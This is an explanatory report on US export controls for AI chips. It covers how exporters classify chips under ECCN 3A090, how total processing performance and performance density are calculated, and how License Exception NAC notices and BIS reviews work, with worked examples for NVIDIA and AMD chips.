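# Self-certification and technical disclosure for AI chips under US export rules

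## What US export rules ask chip exporters to declare

US export controls on AI chips limit which advanced processors companies may sell to which foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It sets limits based on how fast a chip calculates, how large it is, and how quickly it moves data. Chipmakers work out these figures for each product, use them to decide which legal category the product belongs to and, for some sales, send them to BIS before anything ships. These duties also cover many chips that factories abroad make with US technology.

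Depending on the sale, an exporter may have to state a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak rate of operations multiplied by the bit length of each operation, whatever the workload. The exporter may also have to state performance density (TPP divided by chip area), the chip's data rates to its memory and to other equipment, the capacity of the memory inside its package, and its peak power draw. No single form covers all of these. BIS does not ask how well a chip trains AI models or how much energy it uses to run them, although people sometimes describe the declaration that way.

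### BIS and its control list

BIS has authority over "dual-use" items, which BIS's *How to Request an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN)* defines as goods, software and technology with both military and civilian applications. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The EAR include the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a five-character ECCN. BIS's *Classify your item* explains that the first digit gives the broad category, the letter gives the product group, and the last three digits identify the entry.

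Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. The most powerful chips are in paragraph 3A090.a, a less powerful group is in 3A090.b, and high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory that supplies a processor with data quickly) is in 3A090.c. Several other entries, such as the one for encryption equipment, have a ".z" paragraph for products that contain a controlled chip. A product that fits no entry is "EAR99", and a company can usually export it without a license.

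A license is permission from BIS for a particular export. Under BIS's *License exceptions*, a license exception is a standing permission for a company that meets stated conditions to ship something that would otherwise need a license. When a company applies for a license, BIS's review policy depends on the destination and the item. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows strong reason otherwise. Case-by-case review has no such default. For advanced chips, the usual policy is presumption of denial for Macau, China and the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR). According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that the license requirement also applies to buyers elsewhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries.

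BIS justifies the controls on military grounds. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), developers can use advanced chips to train AI models that improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and China seeks the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation to these dangers. (That rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.) A chip's design doesn't reveal how it will be used, since weapons laboratories, hospitals and online shops want the same processors. BIS therefore controls chips first by capability and covers buyers and uses in separate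 rules.

### Who classifies a chip

No official measures a chip before its maker classifies it. BIS says exporters can find an item's ECCN by asking the manufacturer, classifying the item themselves, or requesting an official classification. An exporter who asks the manufacturer may well get a self-classification, in which the company made its own calculations, read the control list and decided which ECCN applies.

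Chipmakers publish some of the results. NVIDIA's *Export Regulations* lists the ECCNs that NVIDIA applies to its own products, with the number of a BIS ruling where one exists. NVIDIA provides the list for information only and without warranty. AMD (2026) publishes export figures for its EPYC server processors, but in an older measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, rather than TPP.

A company unsure which ECCN describes its product can ask BIS to decide. BIS then issues a classification with a tracking number, called a CCATS number after the system that generates it. Even then, BIS works from documents. Under § 748.3 of the EAR, the applicant must attach specifications or brochures detailed enough for BIS to classify the item. The applicant must also recommend an ECCN and explain the recommendation in terms of the technical parameters in that entry, or explain what ambiguity prevented a recommendation.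 The classification does not determine whether the product is subject to the EAR in the first place, since another agency may have jurisdiction.

Companies can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion on how it interprets its rules or whether a particular transaction needs a license. The opinion does not bind BIS to grant a license later, but it can shape an industry. In 2009 BIS concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), foreign data centers could therefore rent out computing power to customers who could not have bought the chips without a license. BIS did not limit this practice until November 2026.

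Self-classification leaves companies to interpret a difficult text at their own risk, and some have complained. In comments BIS answered in 2023, one commenter argued that only a few specialists could fully understand the first chip rule, and that others would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful sales out of caution. Another estimated that the rule affected tens of millions of components, products and pieces of technology, each needing some analysis or handling. BIS did not accept that the rule was so hard to understand, but it rewrote 3A090, partly to simplify the calculations.

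### Classifying, notifying, certifying and reporting

A company classifies its chips in-house. It includes the resulting Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) in later paperwork, but can keep the underlying calculations in its own files unless the figures are required for a particular authorization route.

Notifying means telling BIS about a planned sale and then waiting for an answer. The main example is a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which can allow a company to sell certain chips to China without a full license application. The seller supplies a short set of facts that BIS uses to check that the chip is eligible, and does not have to argue that the sale is a good idea.

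When a company certifies something, it formally states a fact and is legally liable if the statement is false. Certifications can cover much more than the chip itself. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a seller who wants an application to export an Nvidia H200 to China considered case by case must certify, among other things, that US customers have enough supply and that the product is not for a military user. Companies also certify facts to one another. In 2022, BIS published a model certificate that businesses can use along the supply chain when a foreign-made product might fall under the EAR because of the US technology behind it.

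In some cases, exporters can ship chips without a license only if they meet reporting requirements. Since November 2026, for instance, exporters have needed a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia unless the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets those requirements.

A sale can involve one or several of these acts. A company whose chip falls below every threshold may only need to classify it. A company selling H200s to a Chinese cloud provider classifies the chip, applies for a license, states its performance figures, certifies the facts about supply and use, and later sends BIS a testing laboratory's confirmation of the figures. A false statement at any of these steps can lead to penalties. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, only the Commerce Department investigates violations of the EAR and enforces the regulations.

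### One chip from calculation to customs

Suppose a US company designs a gaming graphics card whose processor is fast enough to meet 3A090.a. The company's engineers calculate the processor's TPP from the design's peak speed, then divide the TPP by the "applicable die area". Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) explains that this area includes the whole of each logic die made with advanced, non-planar transistors. The compliance staff compare both results with the control list and record the classification.

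A retailer in Shanghai now wants to buy the card. A license application would face a presumption of denial, but the card may qualify for License Exception NAC, because the exception excludes 3A090.a chips only if the maker designs or markets them for data centers. The company screens the buyer because NAC does not override most of the separate bans on particular users and uses. It also gets a written purchase order.

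The company then files a notice in SNAP-R, BIS's online application system, using the ordinary export license form with "NAC" in the box for special purposes. BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, in its version of November 2024, lists the technical contents: the TPP, the performance density, and a data sheet or similar document showing how the company designs and markets the card. That document matters as much as the numbers here, because an equally fast card sold for data centers would not qualify.

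The company must file at least 25 calendar days before shipping. Within that time, BIS can reply that the sale needs a license. Otherwise, BIS's tracking system shows on the twenty-fifth day whether the company may use the exception and, if so, gives a confirmation number. The company enters that number under a license code in the Automated Export System, the electronic system for export declarations. US customs announced the code in the Cargo Systems Messaging Service's *New BIS License Types C67 (NAC) (Notification required) and C68 (NAC)*. The card can then leave the country with no outside test required, and the company keeps its export records for five years.

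### The rules since 2022

BIS has built the system in stages, and the figures it asks for changed along the way.

- **October 2022:** BIS (2022) restricted advanced chips and supercomputer uses, creating the entries 3A090 and 4A090.
- **October 2023:** BIS replaced the performance tests in 3A090 with simpler ones, widened the list of countries and created NAC.
- **April 2024:** BIS (2024) split NAC in two, leaving NAC for sales that need a notice and moving the rest to a new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA).
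- **January 15, 2025:** BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set out worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controls on the weights of some AI models.
- **January 16, 2025:** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories and packaging companies new checks to make.
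- **May 2025:** BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records.
- **January 2026:** BIS moved exports of H200-class chips from the United States to China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions.
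- **November 2026:** BIS brought data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely under license requirements, added five countries to the license list and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

The AI Diffusion Rule still causes confusion because it stayed in the regulations for a year and a half while BIS declined to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the resulting doubt over which parts remained valid. One such part is a requirement that license applicants state the aggregate TPP of each export item, meaning the total TPP of all the chips. The requirement still appeared in August 2026 in the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a private website. The same paragraph mentions per-country allocations, which were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, so the requirement may have been removed when the rule was rescinded.

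### Which route asks for which figure

In the table, "calculated" means the company works out the figure for its own decision, and "stated" means it gives the figure to BIS.

| Route | TPP | Performance density | Memory and interconnect bandwidth | Memory capacity in the package | Peak power draw | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classification under 3A090 | Calculated | Calculated | No | No | No | No |
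| NAC notice | Stated | Stated | No | No | No | No |
| License application in general (August 2026 text) | – | – | – | – | – | Stated |
| Case-by-case review for China and Macau | Stated | No | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated, to compare sales to China and Macau with US sales |
| Data centers serving companies from China and other D:5 countries or Macau | – | – | – | – | – | Calculated, against a limit of 12,000,000 |

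A dash means that the provision does not mention that figure, though another step in the same sale may call for it. The table does not fit chip factories and packagers well. For them, BIS presumes that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a. BIS (2026) describes three ways to overcome this presumption, which involve approved or authorized chip designers and approved packaging companies.

Performance density is one of the two figures in a NAC notice, but it is not part of the China application. Peak power draw appears only in the China application, and BIS sets no limit on it there. To be eligible for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP, either for one chip or added up across many, is the only measure that appears on every route in the table.

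## How total processing performance is calculated

An engineer with a chip's data sheet can work out its total processing performance (TPP) in a few minutes. In its October 2023 rule, BIS defined it this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The bit length is the length in bits of the numbers the chip multiplies. The company does this calculation for each processing unit on the chip and adds the results. The same formula applies to graphics processors, tensor processors, programmable logic chips and chips built for a single application.

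A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, whatever its size. A chip with a lower TPP can still fall under 3A090 if its TPP is high for its die area. This second test applies only to chips that their makers design or market for data centers, so a gaming or workstation chip is covered only if its TPP is at least 4,800.

### Multiply-accumulates and the factor of 2

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third: D = A × B + C. AI models spend most of their computing time on steps like this, because they multiply tables of numbers (matrices) by multiplying many pairs of entries and adding up the products.

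Since 2017, NVIDIA's data center chips have had units for this work called Tensor Cores. In one tick of the chip's clock, each first-generation Tensor Core multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third, which takes 64 multiply-accumulates (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The V100, the first chip to have them, contained 640 Tensor Cores and ran at up to 1.53 billion ticks per second. Multiplying the three figures gives about 62.7 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so the V100's MacTOPS is 62.7. This number follows from the chip's design, so calculating it doesn't require timing the chip.

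NVIDIA advertised the V100 at 125 trillion operations per second, which is twice its rate of multiply-accumulate operations, because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately. BIS put the 2 in the formula to match that convention. An exporter who starts from the data sheet already has the doubled figure and only needs to multiply it by the bit length. For the V100's 16-bit numbers, that gives 125 × 16 = 2,000.

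### Why bit length is a multiplier

AI chips can work with numbers of different lengths. Longer numbers are more precise, but they take up more memory and need larger circuits. A chip can usually perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. A plain count of operations would therefore make the same chip look about twice as powerful when it uses 8-bit numbers.

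NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 1,248 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Multiplying each rate, in trillions, by its bit length gives a TPP of 4,992 in all three modes.

Counting operations without adjusting for bit length can mislead in other settings too. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a popular account of how fast NVIDIA's chips improve, for mixing speeds measured at 16 bits with speeds measured at 4 bits. They find that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. BIS still uses an unadjusted count in one lower-level entry, 3A991.p, which covers chips that perform 8 trillion operations per second or more.

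When an operation involves numbers of different lengths, BIS uses the length of the longest number being multiplied and ignores the length of the running total. For example, early Tensor Cores could multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products to a 32-bit total, which counts as a 16-bit operation. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number, the operation counts as 8-bit.

Until 2006, US export rules rated computers by composite theoretical performance, a measure that included operations on short numbers. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials from the Defense, State, Energy and Commerce departments and other agencies concluded that the measure no longer met national security objectives. It gave computers built from cheap, widely available microprocessors the same rating as specially ordered high-performance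 machines that mattered more to national security. Adjusted Peak Performance, which AMD still publishes for its server processors, replaced it and counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more.

Measuring performance on 64-bit numbers suited scientific computing, which often needs very precise results, but it would miss most of what an AI chip can do. NVIDIA's H200 performs about 67 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers and 989.5 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying each figure by its bit length narrows the gap, but the 64-bit score is still only 4,288, compared with 15,832 for 16-bit.

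### Which speed to use

A data sheet may list a dozen speeds for one chip. BIS attached technical notes to the formula that tell companies which one to use. (They can be hard to look up, because the main definition was Technical Note 1 in 2023 and BIS cited it as Technical Note 2 in January 2026.)

If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the company must compare the highest resulting score with the limits, even if its customers use a lower-scoring mode.

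TPP uses the chip's theoretical maximum speed, which BIS assumes is the highest value the manufacturer claims in its "annual or brochure", presumably a misprint for "a manual or brochure". Real programs run more slowly, sometimes much more slowly, but this doesn't affect TPP. Using the advertised peak lets outsiders check the calculation without having the chip. If the marketing department publishes a higher peak than the engineers used, the compliance staff have to explain the difference or classify the chip by the higher number.

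**The speed is for dense matrices.** BIS excludes the gain some chips get from skipping part of the work when many of the numbers in a matrix are zero. NVIDIA's chips do this when at least two of every four neighboring values are zero, and NVIDIA often advertises the resulting speed, which is up to twice as high.

Without the rule about dense matrices, the H200 would exceed the TPP limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review of sales to China. NVIDIA rates the chip at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with the speed-up for zeros, which would give a TPP of 31,664. The dense figure gives 15,832, so the H200 qualifies. An exporter who doubled the correct dense figure, forgetting that the data sheet already includes the factor of 2, would also arrive at 31,664.

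The notes require companies to add up all the processing units on a chip but don't define "processing unit". This leaves unclear whether to add an AI chip's general-purpose cores to its specialized matrix units, since both can perform multiply-accumulates. AMD rates the MI325X's general-purpose cores at about 163 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Including them would add roughly 5,200 to the chip's TPP and bring it to about 26,000, but in January 2026 BIS named the MI325X as an example of a chip below 21,000. BIS therefore doesn't seem to add the two together, and companies appear to be safe using only the fastest advertised mode.

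### Chips made of several dies

A die is a single piece of silicon. Manufacturing equipment limits how large a die can be, so chipmakers increasingly put several in one package and connect them. As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, smaller dies can also save money, because a larger share of them have no defects.

A package with two or more dies counts as one chip for export purposes. The 3A090 entry relies on a list of integrated circuits elsewhere in the regulations, and that list includes "multichip" circuits, in which two or more dies sit on a common base. The company adds up the TPP of all the dies. AMD's MI325X, for example, has eight compute dies that would each score about 2,600 alone, for a total of about 20,800.

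Two dies with a slow link between them have the same TPP as two identical dies with a fast link, although the second pair would be more useful for large AI models. In 2022, BIS applied the 4,800 threshold only to chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips, but it dropped that condition in 2023.

Under 3A090, chips in separate packages are scored separately. AMD sells a platform with eight fully connected MI325X chips, according to its *Supercharging AI and HPC*. Each chip has a TPP of about 20,800, and the platform falls under 4A090 because it contains these chips. The combined TPP, about 166,400, matters only for rules that use aggregate TPP.

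### How current chips score

The table applies the formula to four chips, using the makers' figures for dense matrices. The rate is in trillions of operations per second and already includes the factor of 2.

| Chip | Bit length | Peak rate | TPP | Compared with 4,800 | Compared with 21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 16 | 312 | 4,992 | Above | Below |
| NVIDIA H200 | 16 | 989.5 | 15,832 | Above | Below |
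| NVIDIA H200 | 8 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Above | Below |
| AMD MI325X | 16 | 1,300 | 20,800 | Above | Below |
| AMD MI325X | 8 | 2,600 | 20,800 | Above | Below |
| NVIDIA B300 | 8 | 5,000 | 40,000 | Above | Above |
| NVIDIA B300 | 4 | 15,000 | 60,000 | Above | Above |

BIS illustrates the 4,800 threshold with a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The A100 is only 4% above the threshold. The H200 scores more than three times the threshold and the MI325X more than four times, so both are clearly 3A090.a chips.

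A chip with a TPP below 21,000 still needs a license for China, but it can qualify for case-by-case review. At 16 bits, a TPP of 21,000 corresponds to 1,312.5 trillion operations per second. The H200 is about 25% below the threshold. The MI325X is less than 1% below it, and the margin is even smaller using AMD's more exact rate of 1,307.4 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 20,918. BIS may well have chosen 21,000 to make the MI325X eligible for case-by-case review.

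Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the recent changes to US policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. How much it shrinks in practice depends on how many licenses BIS grants.

A fixed limit also becomes stricter as chips improve. According to the same researchers, the dense 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's data center chips doubled about every 1.43 years. At that pace, speed grows a little more than fourfold in three years, which is close to the ratio of 21,000 to 4,800. The 21,000 limit BIS set in January 2026 was therefore about as high relative to new chips as the 4,800 limit was in late 2022, although BIS kept 4,800 as the threshold for control.

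### When the 4-bit mode scores highest

On the A100, H200 and MI325X, halving the bit length doubles the speed, so TPP stays the same. On NVIDIA's B300, from the Blackwell Ultra generation, going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers triples the speed. The fastest version of the chip performs about 5,000 trillion dense operations per second with 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 40,000, and about 15,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 60,000. The highest score counts, so the B300's TPP is 60,000.

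The B300 falls under 3A090.a whether its TPP is calculated from its 4-bit or 8-bit speed, and both scores are too high for case-by-case review under the January 2026 policy. The difference matters when BIS adds chips together. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 limit for data centers serving Chinese companies is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A data center reaches that limit with 200 B300s when their 4-bit speed is counted, but would need 300 if only the 8-bit speed counted.

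A faster 4-bit mode could change the classification of a smaller chip. Suppose a gaming chip performs 500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 4,000, and is outside 3A090. If its designers add a 4-bit mode that is three times as fast, as on the B300, the TPP rises to 6,000 and the chip falls under 3A090.a. The company would then need a license or a license exception to sell it in China, even if the chip were no faster at its customers' existing tasks.

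### Why people call it "training throughput"

People sometimes describe TPP as a chip's training throughput, meaning how much work it can do per second when training an AI model. BIS's own explanations encourage this. In 2023 it justified the controls by citing the dangers of models "trained on" advanced chips, and in November 2026 it wrote that its new restrictions would make it harder for companies from arms-embargoed countries to train advanced models.

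During training, a chip usually processes many examples at once, so it can use each number it fetches from memory in many calculations. The speed of its arithmetic, which TPP measures, therefore often limits how fast training runs. Running a finished model, known as inference, often depends more on memory speed. When a chatbot writes an answer piece by piece, the chip may have to read much of the model from memory for every piece while doing relatively little arithmetic. A chip with a high TPP but slow memory can therefore perform poorly at inference.

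The TPP formula counts a multiply-accumulate the same whether it is part of training, inference, a weather forecast or a video game, so a company can't lower a chip's TPP by selling it as an inference chip. On the B300, the score that counts comes from the 4-bit mode, which developers use mostly for inference, although some have begun to train models with 4-bit numbers.

BIS has also written rules to cover both training and inference. The January 2026 policy requires the receiving facility in China or Macau to control its customers' access to rented computing power for both. In the November 2026 rule, BIS describes the danger as computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models. That rule exempts data centers' work for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, but it does so through a separate exception that does not change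 the chips' TPP.

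## Performance density and the notice required before shipping mid-range chips

In October 2023 BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its advanced logic silicon in square millimeters. BIS explained that with a limit on TPP alone, buyers could match a restricted data center chip by combining a larger number of smaller ones. For example, a buyer who couldn't get one chip with a TPP of 6,000 could connect three with a TPP of 2,000 each.

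Density suits this purpose because it stays the same when someone combines identical chips. Three chips have three times the TPP of one, but also three times the area. The ratio also stays the same when a company scales a design down. NVIDIA's A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimeters, which gives a density of 6.04. A half-size A100 sold as a separate product would have a TPP of 2,496, far below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 6.04. BIS set the density limit for its strictest category at 5.92, so a half-size A100 for data centers would fall under 3A090.a along with the full one.

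For the H200, which has a logic die of 814 square millimeters, the calculation is:

15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

The H200's TPP alone puts it in 3A090.a, so its performance density doesn't affect its classification. Density would matter for a smaller chip. A data center chip as dense as the H200 would stay in 3A090 until its size was reduced to about 82 square millimeters, a tenth of the H200's, at which point its TPP would fall below 1,600.

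### Which silicon counts

BIS calls the divisor the "applicable die area", which covers all logic dies made on a process with "non-planar" transistors. A transistor is a tiny switch, with a gate that turns the current through a channel on and off. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat in the surface of the silicon. In a non-planar one, the channel is an upright fin or a stack of sheets, and the gate surrounds it on several sides. Leading factories moved from planar transistors to fins during the 2010s, and every current high-end AI chip uses non-planar transistors.

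Companies count the area of the whole die. According to Morgan Lewis, this includes the parts taken up by static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory built into a processor. Because performance is divided by area, counting SRAM lowers the density. A die that is half SRAM has a lower density than the same die filled with arithmetic units, even if the memory makes the chip more useful.

In a package with several small dies, or chiplets, the company adds up the areas of the logic chiplets with non-planar transistors and leaves out those with planar ones. BIS's *2023 Frequently Asked Questions* also exclude high-bandwidth memory because it is not logic. If a manufacturer stacks logic dies, the area of every level counts, not just the stack's footprint.

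Suppose a processor has a TPP of 3,000 and a 300-square-millimeter computing die stacked on a connection die of the same size. If both dies have non-planar transistors, the applicable area is 600 square millimeters and the performance density is 5. If the lower die has planar transistors, only the upper one counts and the density is 10. The version with the older technology therefore falls in the stricter category. This prevents a company from lowering a chip's density by adding cheap planar silicon, though it can still do so with more expensive non-planar silicon.

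Performance density is undefined for a chip with only planar transistors, since such a chip has no applicable die area to divide by. This probably matters little in practice, because density is only used for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, which is hard to reach with these older transistors.

### How TPP and density combine

A data center chip falls under 3A090.a if it meets either of these conditions:

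- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more

It falls under 3A090.b, the less powerful group, if it meets either of these:

- a TPP from 2,400 to under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to under 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 to under 5.92

Put together, the conditions form a grid.

| TPP | Density under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
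|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Outside 3A090 | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

The last condition for 3A090.b has no upper limit on TPP, so on a literal reading a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and a density of 4 falls under both 3A090.a and 3A090.b. The overlap doesn't help sellers, because the license exception for mid-range chips excludes any data center chip that meets the limits in 3A090.a.

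Three invented data center chips show how much the area matters.

| Invented chip | TPP | Applicable die area (mm²) | Density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,000 | 300 | 6.7 | 3A090.a |
| Medium | 3,000 | 600 | 5.0 | 3A090.b |
| Large | 2,000 | 800 | 2.5 | Outside 3A090 |

The small chip is in the same category as the H200, although it has about an eighth of the H200's TPP. The large chip is as fast as the small one, but 3A090 doesn't cover it.

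A buyer who wanted to match one H200 on TPP would need eight of either the large or the small chips. Eight large chips contain 6,400 square millimeters of advanced silicon, compared with 2,400 for eight small ones. The large chips would probably cost much more to make and take up more room and power. So the density limit makes it more expensive to build a powerful system from uncontrolled chips, but doesn't prevent it. BIS seems to have accepted a similar trade-off for 3A090.b, which it described as covering chips that a developer with enough resources could use to train large AI systems.

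The grid also means that, in practice, a data center chip with a single die needs a TPP below 2,400 to avoid a license requirement under 3A090. Standard manufacturing equipment can't print a die much larger than 850 square millimeters. At that size, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of about 2.8 and falls under 3A090.b. A chip with a TPP above 2,400 would need a density below 1.6 to stay outside 3A090. That would take more than 1,500 square millimeters of advanced logic, and therefore at least two very large dies. NVIDIA's H20, with a TPP of about 2,368, is just under the 2,400 limit.

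### Chips "designed or marketed" for data centers

The density limits apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centers. If the maker of the small chip in the table had designed and marketed it for gaming instead, the chip would be outside 3A090, though the company might still need a license under another entry. The exemption extends to finished products, so a laptop containing that chip wouldn't fall under 4A090.

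BIS made this exemption because consumer chips keep improving, and fixed limits would otherwise have covered more and more graphics cards and home computers. BIS also asked the public to suggest parameters that would better separate such chips from those useful for training large AI systems. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, argued for narrowly tailored controls in *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), noting that US semiconductor exports were worth $61.1 billion in 2022, behind only refined oil, airplanes, crude oil and natural gas.

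The density limits apply to a chip if a company either designs or markets it for data centers. A gaming chip advertised to data center operators therefore loses the exemption, as does a server chip advertised only to gamers.

BIS judges a chip's intended use mainly from the data sheet or similar document that a company sends with a NAC notice. BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* describes the choice as "datacenter or consumer use", but workstation cards for engineers and film studios fit neither category.

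All of this evidence comes from the seller, who can rewrite marketing more easily than disguise a card's design. A gaming card usually has its own fans and monitor sockets, while many server cards have neither. An official who doubted a data sheet could look for these features, but BIS hasn't made them part of the definition. The definition also doesn't cover the case where a company uses the same die in a gaming card and a server card, as chipmakers often do. A cautious company would treat the shared die as a data center chip, while a less cautious one would classify each card by how it sells that card.

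A card's classification under 3A090 doesn't depend on how the buyer uses it. If a data center operator fills a hall with gaming cards, they still count as gaming cards. Separate bans on particular users and uses may still block the sale.

BIS has reversed the default for some chips that come straight from a factory. It now presumes that they belong in 3A090.a, which includes presuming that they are for data centers.

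### Who has to file a notice

BIS introduced License Exception NAC for "consumer-grade" chips, but it also covers some data center chips. Eligible chips are either data center chips in 3A090.b or chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more for gaming and other uses outside data centers. Computers and circuit boards that contain an eligible chip also qualify. Data center chips in 3A090.a never qualify, whether they are classified there because of their TPP or their performance density.

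| Chip | For data centers | For other uses |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | License | NAC notice |
| TPP under 4,800, within 3A090.a because of density | License | Outside 3A090 |
| Within 3A090.b | NAC notice | Outside 3A090 |

The table shows what a seller needs to ship each of three hypothetical chips to China. Only the medium chip can use NAC as a data center product. The small chip needs a license, and the large chip needs neither a license nor NAC.

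The exporter files the notice. If the goods are already abroad, the company sending them on to another country (the "reexporter") files it. The notice is required for shipments to Macau, China and the other countries in Country Group D:5. It is also required for shipments anywhere else if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, as with a Beijing company's subsidiary in Frankfurt. Holland & Knight report that the underlying license requirement for such buyers covers 3A090.b as well as 3A090.a.

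### What goes into the notice

Besides the ordinary details of the sale, BIS asks for the chip's TPP, its performance density and the document on design and marketing. BIS can calculate the die area, which it doesn't ask for, by dividing the TPP by the performance density. For the medium chip, 3,000 divided by 5 gives 600 square millimeters, which an official could compare with the die size in the maker's technical papers or an independent teardown. The seller doesn't need a BIS classification to file, but BIS said in 2023 that having one would help because its staff would already know how the product performs.

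BIS limits each notice to six items and recommends keeping it to one model number. A notice can name only one ultimate consignee (the party abroad that finally receives the goods) and one end user. If a notice names more than one of either, BIS returns it without acting on it.

BIS also says that a distributor may not be a party to the notice. This is a small inconvenience for data center chips, since a cloud company can buy directly from the maker. The rule is harder to meet for gaming cards, which makers usually sell through distributors and shops to thousands of people whose names they never learn. BIS's filing instructions don't say whether a shop that resells to the public counts as a distributor. If it does, the sale to a Shanghai retailer described at the start would fail at this step, even though the card qualifies.

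One notice can cover repeated sales of the same items to the same end user, as long as the total quantity and value stay within the amounts stated, which can be estimates of future sales. A company with an order for 500 cards could give notice of 5,000 if it expected more orders from that customer, but it would still need a written purchase order for each shipment. Commercial samples don't need a purchase order, although they may need a notice.

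### The 25-day review

The 25-day period begins when BIS registers the notice in SNAP-R. BIS reviews the notice with the other agencies that handle export controls. Three things can pause the period: a lapse in government funding, a catastrophic event such as extreme weather, and a computer system failure lasting several days. If BIS registers a notice on March 1, the answer is due on March 26. A ten-day government shutdown during that period would move the due date to April 5.

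The notice can end in one of three ways:

- **BIS clears the sale.** The company gets a confirmation number on the twenty-fifth day.
- **BIS requires a license.** It can inform the company at any point during the 25 days, or the tracking system can show on the last day that NAC isn't available.
- **BIS returns the notice without action,** for example because it names two end users. The company can correct the notice and file again.

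A company can't treat the lack of a reply to its notice as permission to ship. According to the Cargo Systems Messaging Service, the customs filing system returns a fatal error if an exporter leaves out the confirmation number.

Because of the presumption of denial for most chips going to China, a negative answer to a NAC notice will often end the sale.

BIS can give that answer even if the chip meets every technical condition. *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collection 0694-0088* (Albanese, 2023) was addressed to the White House budget office, which had to approve the new paperwork. Albanese, then a director at BIS, wrote that the notice would let BIS and its partner agencies evaluate the national security risk of the chips, and called the procedure "a prior notification and approval process". That describes NAC better than the exception's name does, because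 BIS still decides, even though NAC is less burdensome than a license application and the seller knows when the answer will come.

The share of NAC notices that BIS refuses would show whether the process lets companies export mid-range chips or mostly leads to quick refusals. Albanese's request contains no forecast of how many notices BIS would receive or clear. A count of approvals alone would be misleading, because companies may not file notices they expect BIS to refuse, and BIS returns some notices without a decision. One commenter on the 2022 chip rule similarly asked that any license figures BIS released include applications returned without action and licenses granted with restrictive conditions.

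### Sales that need no notice

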